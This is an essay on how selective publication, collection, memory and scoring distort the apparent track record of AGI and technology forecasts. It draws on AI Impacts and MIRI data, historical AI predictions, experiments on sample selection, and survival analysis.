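Published forecasts can be too optimistic even if every analyst is honest. Das, Guo and Zhang (2005), in *Analysts' Selective Coverage and Subsequent Performance of Newly Public Firms*, note that McNichols and O'Brien found no evidence that analysts inflated their first ratings of a company to please its management. But analysts were slower to report bad news. The median gap was 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades. An executive who privately comes to expect AGI later than they publicly predicted may likewise put off saying so, and the earlier date stands until they do.

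Analysts' silence about a company can itself help forecast its performance. Das and colleagues estimated how many analysts should have covered each of 4,082 companies that went public between 1986 and 2000, given its size, underwriters and other characteristics. From the seventh to the 42nd month after listing, shares in companies with fewer analysts than expected returned 8% a year less than those of similar companies, while shares in companies with more analysts than expected returned 0.7% more. *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance* (Scherbina, 2008) found that a company's earnings were more likely to disappoint when a larger share of its analysts had stopped updating their forecasts.

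Anyone collecting AI executives' predicted dates should therefore also note who declined to give one and who stopped giving them. The parallel with analysts is imperfect, because an analyst can switch to covering another company, while the head of an AI company has to keep talking about AI. Selective coverage also became a weaker source of analysts' optimism between 1980 and 1996. *Security Analyst Independence* suggests that this was because the number of analysts grew faster than the number of companies, and the share of companies with at least one analyst rose from 26% to 66%. If reporters routinely asked every AI executive for a date, fewer predictions of distant dates would likewise go unrecorded.

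### How much earlier public statements are

To measure the effect, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with statements by similar people in the MIRI collection. In three, the survey median fell within the range of the comparable statements. In the other four, it was 2 years earlier in one and 7, 11 and 23 years later in the others. AI Impacts (2015) put the overall difference at less than a decade, but elsewhere it gives a range of zero to two decades and calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous".

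People who volunteer predictions may expect AI earlier than their recorded dates suggest. Someone who says that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it in 2040, but the collection records 2060. Survey answers are more often the person's actual median, so the true difference between the two groups could be larger.

In the model field from the previous section, members' estimates average 20 years with a standard deviation of 10. If everyone with an above-average estimate kept quiet, the published average would be 12 years, which is 8 years too early. If the standard deviation were 2 years, the published average would be only 1.6 years too early. Opinions about AGI vary by many decades, so a difference of less than a decade suggests that many people who expect late dates do state them.

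The differences of 2 years earlier and 7 years later are both for AGI researchers, the closest group to insiders in these data. Selective publication therefore seems to have had little effect on their dates, though the samples are small. The executives' dates in the previous section were about two decades earlier than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If the 2015 estimate still holds, the choice to speak in public would explain less than half of that gap. But the estimate may not hold for executives, who have more to gain from predicting an early date than most people in the MIRI collection had.

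Surveys are less prone to this kind of selection because people answer questions by default. A respondent doesn't need a surprising opinion or a cause to promote, and ticking a box takes far less effort than writing a book. People usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and they answer anonymously, so they gain no publicity from a bold date. Anyone reading the results can also check whether the organisers counted the people who said "not by then". (Surveys do nothing about optimists being more likely to enter the field in the first place.)

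People can still decline to take part, and those who decline may hold different views. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues examined this problem for the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only 15% of the AI researchers they contacted responded, a total of 2,778 people, in October 2023. The team paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. They also kept the invitation vague, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, though it linked to their earlier surveys.

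Afterwards they looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The biggest difference was that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Most of the characteristics they checked had no significant association with respondents' views on when human-level AI would arrive. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about that question, so the survey had not drawn mainly on enthusiasts.

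These checks make a large bias less likely but can't rule one out, because two researchers with the same background can disagree by fifty years about when AGI will arrive. The shortage of industry researchers is also a bigger problem for a study of insiders than for a study of the whole field.

Another weakness of surveys is that the wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others how likely this was within fixed numbers of years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34, a larger difference than AI Impacts found between statements and surveys.

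### Who collects the predictions

Even a public prediction with a clear date has to come to the attention of whoever is making the list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather the MIRI collection, and Muehlhauser later sorted the 65 forecasts in the edited version by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, largely around a few mailing lists. Another 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these groups supplied 46 of the 65 forecasts, or 71%. (Muehlhauser gives the number of others as 29, but a total of 65 leaves only 19.)

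Many of these forecasts were easy for the institute's contractors to find because the institute had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the institute's co-founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, participated heavily in one of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser thinks people with other connections, for example in machine learning, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. The dates in that set could well have been later, since among statements made since 2000, the median predicted year was 2030 for futurists and 2051 for AI researchers outside AGI.

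Eighteen people who regularly talk to each other also provide less evidence than 18 strangers would, since they may have taken their predicted dates from one another. The original collection counted some people more than once, and AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* lists five of them, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser counted only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Researchers may have stopped making such predictions after the disappointments of the early 1970s, as histories of the field suggest, or the contractors may not have known where to look.

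Reporters also collect predictions, and they choose whom to call. Over 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered and scored thousands of predictions from hundreds of political experts, a project he describes in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes his finding that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". An article from Marquette University Law School reports that the more famous experts also predicted less accurately, and blames reporters and television bookers for seeking out people with strong, coherent views. The article goes too far in calling fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy, since Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, also had clearly worse records than the more flexible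 "foxes".

Tetlock's finding is about confidence, and people can be as confident in a late date as in an early one. A television producer may be as interested in a commentator who is certain that AGI will never arrive as in one who is certain that it will arrive in 2028. The same producer may pass over someone who expects it some time between 2030 and 2080. Chief executives get attention because of the companies they run, so the preference for confidence probably has more effect on which of their researchers the public hears from.

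## Which predictions are remembered and quoted

People usually decide which old predictions to quote after the outcome is known, whereas founders choose their careers and reporters choose whom to call beforehand. A wildly wrong prediction makes a better story than a roughly right one, whether the predicted date was far too early or far too late. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, the 42% who expected to wait more than 50 years for human-level machines were right, but the best-known forecasts from the period are much bolder.

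### What the early AI optimists said

Muehlhauser traced many early AI predictions to their original sources and read them in context. One of the most quoted is from Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser finds it unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level AI, although on its own the quote looks like a prediction of it by 1980. In the same passage, Simon described a 1980 in which people still had jobs. He expected machines to take the tasks where their relative advantage was greatest, and people to keep work that needed flexibility in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem-solving and service jobs.

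However, the context changes Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines. Simon distinguished between the work machines would be able to do and the work it would make economic sense to give them, and comparative advantage can leave work for people even if machines can do every job. His forecast about machines was still wrong, because the machines of 1980 could not do all the work a man can do, at any price.

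A more extreme prediction comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". According to two histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied having said this when he saw it in print and wrote a rebuttal. He later called the quotation "made up".

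Darrach's article also gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and describes Shakey, a Stanford robot, as able to travel around the moon for months without a signal from Earth, when the real Shakey could barely navigate a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

It remains unclear what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. The earliest similar remark he found from McCarthy is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter "five to 500 years". By then the field had been through several years of disappointment. McCarthy had founded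 Stanford's AI project in 1963 and, according to Moravec, aimed to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, so his later caution is weak evidence of what he thought in the 1960s.

J.C.R. Licklider's caution is better evidence because he published it in 1960, in a widely read paper on how people and computers could work together. He cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, but Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". People who collect overconfident forecasts have little reason to quote such a wide range.

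Even after all this checking, many early predictions remain that were too optimistic. In 1957 Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine to around 1994, give or take ten years. The other 59% of respondents in the 1972 survey were also wrong.

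Replacing the *Life* quotation with Minsky's own words from 1967 does not change the miss rate, since both predictions missed, but it does lengthen the horizon. The *Life* quotation gives three to eight years, much like the predictions AI executives make today, while Simon, Good and Minsky mostly wrote about periods of 15 years or more when they discussed general intelligence. If *Life* misquoted Minsky, the early history of AI is weaker evidence about predictions for the next few years than people often suppose.

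The AI boom of the early 1980s added few missed dates for human-level AI, though people also remember it as repeating the same broken promise. Muehlhauser's impression is that the boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks, and not about human-level AI. It ended in disappointment, but some expert systems worked. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

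### Famous failures of pessimism

People who argue that AI could arrive sooner than experts expect have favourite quotations too. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that an eminent scientist's confident dismissal of a technology is a reason to be sceptical of the technology, but that scientists' track record isn't good enough to bet our lives on. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in an earlier essay, and both writers relied on the examples of the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi and the aviator Wilbur Wright. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusions but argues that these examples support those conclusions less clearly than the two suggest.

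In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". In Ord's telling, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Aird points out that Rutherford's dismissal helped provoke the discovery, so the timing was no coincidence. Ord adds in a footnote that Szilard may have taken longer than a day, and that Rutherford may have been deliberately playing down a dangerous idea. One reader replied that forecasts that cause their own failure show especially well how unpredictable technology is, which Aird accepted as a fair point.

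Fermi told colleagues in 1939 that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", and by the end of 1942 he was overseeing the first one. When somebody asked him what he meant by the phrase, he said 10%. Ord gives this number in a footnote, but 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* omits it from its summary of the story. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the odds correctly. Suppose 40 eminent physicists each give a 10% chance to a different breakthrough, and four of the breakthroughs happen. A writer could then quote four physicists who had called a breakthrough a remote possibility before it happened, even though the 40 estimates were accurate as a group.

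Some of Aird's readers objected that this hardly helps the public, since most people would take "remote possibility" to mean a chance far below 10%. That is a good reason to ask experts for numbers. It also means Fermi's case may be more a failure of communication than of forecasting.

The only evidence for Wright's prediction is his own account. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he gave it in Paris in November 1908 while accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years", and that the shock of being wrong had kept him from predicting anything since. Wright may have held this view for years or only briefly, and he may have embellished the story for his audience. As Aird notes, he apparently made the prediction once, in private, during many years of work on flying machines. If it had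 been right, he would not have been accepting the medal and would have had no reason to mention the prediction.

Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Wright's remark alongside a 1903 *New York Times* editorial suggesting that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. Yudkowsky linked to a longer list of famous people who had called flight impossible. Aird checked the list's first and last quotations and found support for the first, but found the last only on other pages that repeated it without a source. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people were also calling powered flight decades away when it really was. Those people were right, so they don't appear on lists of bad predictions.

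Yudkowsky also uses the atomic bomb as a more general example, because most of the world first learned of it from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replies that governments had kept the work secret, and that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons programmes, so more people knew than Yudkowsky's example implies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, responds that AI research could become just as secret before its most important advances. If so, only people inside the leading projects would have warning, and outsiders could again be surprised even if they reasoned well from what they knew.

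### What four bad forecasts can show

Even if all four cases (Rutherford, Fermi, Wright and the atomic bomb) were clear examples of experts getting a technology badly wrong, Aird argues, they would prove only that confident experts can be wrong. Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose them to support a point, either by searching for cases or by using ones they already knew. Aird argues that people who look for bad forecasts are almost as likely to find four if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time, so the four cases are very weak evidence of how often experts are right.

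Suppose experts have made 1,000 independent forecasts about new technologies, and a determined reader can find every one that failed. If 1% failed, the reader should expect to find about ten and has a 99% chance of finding at least four. If 99% failed, finding four is certain. Finding four failures therefore gives the reader almost no help in telling which failure rate is correct. Now suppose the reader instead draws four forecasts at random, and all four turn out to have failed. The chance of that is 96% if 99% of forecasts fail and one in 100 million if only 1% do, so this result would be overwhelming evidence that experts are usually wrong.

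Kokotajlo replied that even cherry-picked anecdotes can be useful if they come from a small enough set. If experts were right 99% of the time, the chance of finding four failures among only 100 forecasts, instead of 1,000, would be under 2%, so finding four would be strong evidence that experts were right less often. Kokotajlo's own example was that if there have been only 100 important technological advances, and both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons took almost the whole world by surprise, the chance of another such surprise is at least 2%. He thought both might be among the 20 most important advances, which would raise the minimum to 10%.

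This is a good way to get a minimum from a biased sample, but only if the set of technologies is fixed before anyone looks at which ones were surprising. Someone who ranks technologies by importance after learning how shocking they were can make the percentage as high as they like. Even a small set of technologies can also attract many forecasts. If each of the 100 technologies attracted 50 expert forecasts, a 1% failure rate would produce 50 embarrassing quotations among the 5,000 forecasts, so one eminent doubter isn't enough to show that a technology surprised almost everyone.

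A small minimum failure rate may be enough for Ord's purposes, because if confident dismissals fail even 2% of the time, nobody should bet their life on one. But someone who wants to know how much to trust an AI executive's predicted date needs the actual rate, which could be anywhere from 2% to 100% if all we know is that the minimum is 2%.

Another reader defended small samples in general. If you have no idea whether a jelly baby weighs a tenth of a gram or a kilogram, weighing one tells you a great deal. Aird agreed but answered that representativeness matters more here than sample size. The jelly baby was taken from the packet at random. If someone had searched the whole factory for the heaviest one, its weight would tell you much less about the average.

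Another objection is harder to answer. One reader doubted that these cases are any more flawed than the average 20th-century expert prediction, and complained that people can always find some reason why a failed forecast wasn't serious. Muehlhauser's corrections to the record of early AI are open to the same complaint. Researchers check famous misses because they are famous, and some turn out to be jokes, misquotations or statements whose conditions have been forgotten. Hardly anyone checks hits as closely, though some must also be vague or misquoted. If researchers check only the misses, their corrections will make forecasters look better than they were. A fair check would apply the same tests to every prediction, and preferably the checker wouldn't know which ones came true.

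Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all used cases from the same small set. Most likely, they had read each other or shared a source. But the overlap could also be weak evidence that clear failures by relevant experts are hard to find, since writers with better examples would presumably have used them. Aird had not searched for other cases to check this.

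### Lists chosen by outcome

Some compilers say openly that they chose failures. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists predictions by Yudkowsky under the heading "some cherry-picked examples". In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest, and he thought it would probably destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he was forecasting as an insider. He apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel wrote that a more comprehensive review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky, and claimed only that the record was "at best fairly mixed".

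A reader commenting on the link-post to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* asked why Garfinkel had not collected examples that weren't cherry-picked. Garfinkel later explained that he had used the ones that came to mind because he had not wanted to take the time for a thorough accounting. He regretted not saying so in the original post, since readers needed to know this to judge how representative the examples were. Most people who compile such lists probably face the same problem, because finding all of a person's predictions may take months, while recalling five bad ones takes an afternoon at most.

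Yudkowsky would leave out both of those examples, because he asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel mentions that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, but considers the prediction relevant because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI. Either choice could be reasonable. But if forecasters can choose where their record begins after seeing how their predictions turned out, they can leave out their worst misses, and a critic who can also choose the starting point can make sure to include them.

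Another critic argued that lists like Garfinkel's favour people who say little. The critic thought that anyone who makes big claims about a new subject will end up with a mixed record, which people who make no such claims avoid. The problem is particularly serious for lists that count misses per person. A forecaster who makes 60 predictions and gets 10% wrong has six misses, while one who makes five and gets 60% wrong has only three. Judged by the number of misses alone, the second forecaster looks twice as reliable.

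The longer version of Keenable's list of missed AI deadlines counts this way and has 44 statements by 30 people. Elon Musk has the most, with six, and Keenable writes that the loudest forecasters "missed again and again". They may well be worse forecasters than the others, but people who make more predictions will have more misses at the same miss rate. The list also includes David Levy for losing later extensions of his wager, but its rules exclude the original wager, which he won in 1978.

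Keenable points out that only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. The rules make this likely, because they admit a prediction only after its deadline has passed. If a technology predicted to be 50 years away arrives in two, the prediction is already wrong but can't be included for another 48 years, whereas a failed prediction that it would arrive within two years can be included right away. Applied to aviation in 1910, the rules would have included every inventor who had promised to fly by 1900 and failed, but would have excluded Wilbur Wright's 50-year prediction until 1951.

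A list of successes can be just as selective. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalls a 2015 conference where, as a journalist, he met people who were worried about AI. He wrote a sceptical article about them, which he now regards as a serious mistake. The people he remembers include Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of the company's AI, Claude. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he met. He is most likely to have forgotten the people whose predictions came to nothing, because it is easier to remember meeting someone who later became important.

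Matthews also has stronger evidence. At the end of 2024, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford each made predictions about AI in 2025. Matthews judges these predictions very accurate, except for those about AI companies' revenue, which were much too low. Because the predictions were all for a fixed year, nobody could pick only the ones that came true. But Matthews could still choose which forecasters to cite, and the accuracy of these two doesn't show how the rest of their community did. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 report projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Actual investment was on course to reach $650–700 billion, 25% to 35% more. Matthews fairly treats this as a success, because most people had thought the projection far too high.

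Matthews does mention one counterexample, the Extropians, a group of futurists whose speculations he says went badly wrong. He concludes that people should take seriously the strange-sounding predictions of a community he once dismissed, without necessarily believing them. His examples support that, since a single dramatic success is a reason to listen to that community, but they don't show how often its predictions come true.

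### Do readers allow for missing cases?

A one-sided list would do less harm if readers corrected for what it leaves out. Economists have tested whether people do this in games where the right correction is known. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, had 192 people in a Berlin laboratory decide whether to invest in a series of projects. For each project, the computer rolled three ten-sided dice, and the project succeeded if they added up to at least 22. Participants saw only one of the dice before deciding. At the higher of two stakes, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40.

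Players could also look at how earlier projects had turned out for others in their group, sorted by the number on the die they could see. In the main version of the game, they saw only projects in which another player had invested. Those other players had each seen a different die and tended to invest when it showed a high number, so the visible projects were better than average. For example, a project whose first die shows a 6 has a 15% chance of success. But if other players invest only when their own die shows 6 or more, 30% of the visible projects with a 6 on the first die will have succeeded. Each euro invested returns 51 cents on average at a 15% success rate but €1.02 at 30%, so the visible results make the investment seem just worth making.

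The participants knew how the dice worked, so they could have ignored the past projects and calculated the odds, but most did not. In the last five rounds, people who saw all the past projects invested 28% of the time, while those who saw only the selected projects invested 36% of the time. The best strategy for someone indifferent to risk was to invest 20% of the time. Replacing one person in each group with a computer player that could see all three dice, and so invested only in successes, raised the others' rate to 42%. The computer's skill at choosing made its results more misleading for everyone else. A compiler who gets better at finding misses but not hits likewise produces a more misleading list.

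The selected projects did no detectable harm when all the players in a group saw the same die. A player who saw a 9 could look only at projects where the die showed a 9, so it didn't matter that other people rarely invested when it showed a 4. For the same reason, a recorder's preference for predictions with near dates is harmless if readers compare them only with other near-dated predictions. Readers can't do the same with a list chosen by outcome, because nobody knows the outcome of a new prediction.

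Barron and colleagues then ran a simpler online version with 1,000 people. To infer what participants believed, they compared each person's investments with that person's choices in two lotteries with stated odds, one using the true odds and the other using the odds that the selected projects suggested. Of the 202 participants in the main version, 47% invested exactly as they did in the lottery with the misleading odds, another 33% were partly misled or invested even more, and only 3% matched the lottery with the true odds. Leading questions meant to make participants think about the problem didn't help, and neither did a table showing how many projects earlier players had invested in. Using two dice instead of three helped somewhat.

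A reminder worked better in an easier task. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Suppose someone sees 130, guesses high, and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, and the possible values below 100 average 70, so the best estimate for all six is 110.

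Many participants answered 130 in situations like this, even though they had passed a test on how the computer chose the numbers. Enke's other experiments suggest that the missing numbers often didn't occur to them. A short on-screen note telling them to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see reduced the error by about half. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, used a different investment game and found that almost nobody corrected fully for the missing cases, but that people used simple rules of thumb that partly corrected for them.

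The difference between Enke's results and those of Barron and colleagues may come from how hard the correction is. Once Enke's participants remembered the missing numbers, they only had to add a 70 for each one, whereas the people playing the dice game had to work out unfamiliar probabilities. Garfinkel's label "cherry-picked" is a reminder much like Enke's, and it probably helps some readers. But readers of a list of bad predictions have a harder task than the participants in either experiment, because nobody has told them what determined which predictions the compiler remembered. They may realise that successes are missing but can't tell whether there were five or five hundred.

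## How predictions are counted as hits, misses or not yet due

Suppose five executives predict that a technology will arrive by 2026, 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035, and it arrives in 2030. At the end of 2029, three of the predictions have come due and all three were wrong, a miss rate of 100%. The other two are censored, meaning that nobody can know their outcome yet. A year later the technology exists, so the executives who said 2031 and 2035 were right, and the miss rate falls to three out of five, or 60%.

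The person who checked in 2029 didn't leave out any hits, because there were none. Until a technology arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed is a miss, however good the forecasters are. If the five executives had named 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2033, they would have been much better forecasters, but their miss rate at the end of 2029 would still have been 100%. Saying that every past date for AGI was wrong therefore adds little to saying that AGI hasn't arrived. The number of predictions still open is more useful. At the end of 2029, three of the first group's five dates have passed, compared with one of the second group's.

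### Events that happen early

In a collection that covers many events, deadlines can cause the opposite bias. A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2030 can come true at any time before then, but it can't fail until the deadline has passed. Hits therefore tend to be settled sooner than misses.

Suppose forecasters make 200 predictions at the start of 2020, each with a 50% chance of coming true. Half are due by the end of 2024 and half by the end of 2029, and the predicted events are equally likely to happen at any time before the deadline. By the end of 2024, the first group has 50 hits and 50 misses. The second group has 25 hits and no misses, because its other 75 predictions are still open. Someone who collects every settled prediction gets 75 hits and 50 misses, a miss rate of 40% when the true rate is 50%.

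*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives an example from earthquake forecasting. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. It put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10% in the area around Ridgecrest, where earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck in 2019. If the forecasts are judged only by the earthquakes that have happened so far, the survey will seem to have underestimated the danger, because areas that have had no large earthquake can't count in its favour until the 30 years end in 2038.

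To isolate the effect, Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events and a perfect forecaster, who knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecasts at ten points in time, counting only events whose outcome was known. At each of the first nine points, these events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The forecasts matched the outcomes only at the last point, when every deadline had passed.

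Lehmann also tested real forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The data included 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people about 2,018 events whose outcomes were known in August 2024. The deadlines for 35 of these events had not yet passed. For example, one question was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and they captured it in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

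The direction of that change was certain in advance because all 35 events had already happened. The test is useful for measuring its size, and 1.47 points is a large change to come from 1.7% of the events. A collection of long-range technology predictions would have a far higher share with future deadlines.

The remedy is to keep only predictions whose deadlines have passed, even if that means excluding known outcomes. In the example with 200 predictions, this removes the 25 early hits and leaves 50 hits and 50 misses. Metaculus makes a similar adjustment to its public record.

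At the end of 2030 the technology exists, so two of the five executives' predictions, those with deadlines of 2031 and 2035, have already come true, but oddly the rule still excludes them. The miss rate stays at 100% for another year, drops to 75% at the end of 2031 and reaches 60% only at the end of 2035. The rule is fair in that a hit and a miss with the same deadline enter the record on the same day, but at any given time the record covers only predictions whose deadlines have arrived.

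For recent technologies, the record therefore covers only short horizons. Predictions that AI executives made since the start of 2023, and whose deadlines had passed by the end of 2026, looked at most four years ahead. Their miss rate could be quite different from that of predictions made over the same period for 2035, and collecting the short-range predictions more carefully won't reveal the difference.

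Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, as Legg gave in outline for AGI in 2009. A scorer can then add up the probabilities for the years so far and compare the sum with what has happened. If a forecaster gave only one probability for the whole period, the scorer has to guess how it was spread across the years. For example, if the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of an earthquake over 30 years implies about a 4% chance over the first 11.

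Assuming a constant risk may be reasonable for earthquakes, but it is a poor assumption for technologies. It would turn a 50% chance of AGI within ten years into a 29% chance within five. Executives who expect progress to build on itself would put much less probability on the first five years, so the scorer would blame them for a prediction they hadn't made.

### Using predictions that are not yet due

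Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, can include censored predictions instead of discarding them. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis when some are still alive. If a patient is still alive after five years, researchers know that the patient's survival time is longer than five years. Leaving out living patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

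The same method works for slip, the time between a predicted date and the actual arrival. Suppose eight technologies have passed their predicted dates. Four arrived 1, 2, 4 and 6 years late. The other four have not arrived and are 1, 3, 5 and 8 years late so far. Counting only the four that arrived gives a median slip of 3 years.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the most common method in survival analysis, goes through the arrivals in order. At each one, it takes the technologies known to be still missing just before that point and calculates the share that did not arrive then. It multiplies these shares together.

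| Years late | Technologies still missing and being followed | Arrivals | Estimated share still missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 73% × 3/4 = 55% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 55% × 1/2 = 27% |

The second row starts with six technologies instead of seven because one of those still missing is only a year late, so nobody knows yet whether it will still be missing at two years. The estimated share still missing falls below half at six years, so the median slip is six years, twice the figure from the completed cases alone.

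A track record can include predictions that are not yet due by counting the time since each one was made. If an executive said at the end of 2025 that a technology would take ten years, and it has not arrived by the end of 2029, then 40% of the predicted wait has passed without it. This is weak but useful evidence about the executive's accuracy.

Survival analysis assumes that a technology that drops out of the data has the same prospects as others that were equally late, which may not hold here. If researchers stop following technologies because the companies building them have given up, the estimated slip will be too short. Some technologies may also never arrive. The estimated share yet to arrive might then level off above 50%, leaving no median slip to report.

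Lehmann also warns that survival analysis usually concerns a population, such as patients or machine parts, whereas forecasts can be about unrelated events. A median slip calculated across rockets, drugs and computer programs may not describe any of them. Survival analysis accounts for missing outcomes, but someone still has to decide which technologies are similar enough to analyze together.

### Hedges and probabilities

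Even after a deadline has passed, a scorer has to decide what the speaker predicted. Suppose an executive says of ten different technologies that each "may" arrive by next year, meaning a 30% chance, and three do. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but a scorer who ignores the word "may" counts three hits and seven misses, a miss rate of 70%. A scorer who credits the three successes and excuses the failures because the executive only said "may" counts three hits and no misses, a miss rate of zero.

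Forecasts with explicit probabilities can also be counted as plain misses. The LessWrong user jessicata, who collects and scores AI predictions every year, marked as "False" Aidan McLau's forecast, made with 60% probability, that an OpenAI "o-series" model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The verdict correctly describes what happened in 2025, but, as with Fermi's 10%, it doesn't show that the probability was wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a miss rate of 100% minus their average probability, so 50 forecasts at 60% should include about 20 misses.

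Verdicts that fall between true and false also make misses harder to count. jessicata rated another prediction, about how small a highly capable model could be by the third quarter of 2025, as "False, but close", because a suitable model appeared in the fourth quarter. A prediction about which training method researchers would be using got "Partially correct". Such verdicts are more informative than a bare "false", but someone who later calculates a miss rate has to count each one as a hit or a miss, as with the partly right predictions in the State of AI Report.

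Scorers can also get the deadline wrong. jessicata originally assigned a 2035 deadline to a prediction by the research group Forethought that a century of progress would take place in a decade. A reader pointed out that the decade would begin whenever AI became transformative, and jessicata replaced the entry with a different prediction. If nobody had noticed the error, the prediction could have been counted as a miss in 2035, even though Forethought never gave that date.

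### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations about a world in which AI writes 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

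*Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) soon dropped Amodei's hedges, reporting that within three to six months AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced". A photo caption in the article said Amodei had claimed that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. Someone scoring predictions from the article would count two firm ones, although Amodei had made one fairly confident prediction and mentioned one possibility.

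Most scorers counted the 90% prediction as a miss when the six months ran out in September 2025. jessicata called it "False in the relevant sense". ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged it against the whole software industry and found it nowhere near true. The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F.

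Amodei disagreed. About seven months after the prediction, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether 90% of all code at Anthropic was now AI-written, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

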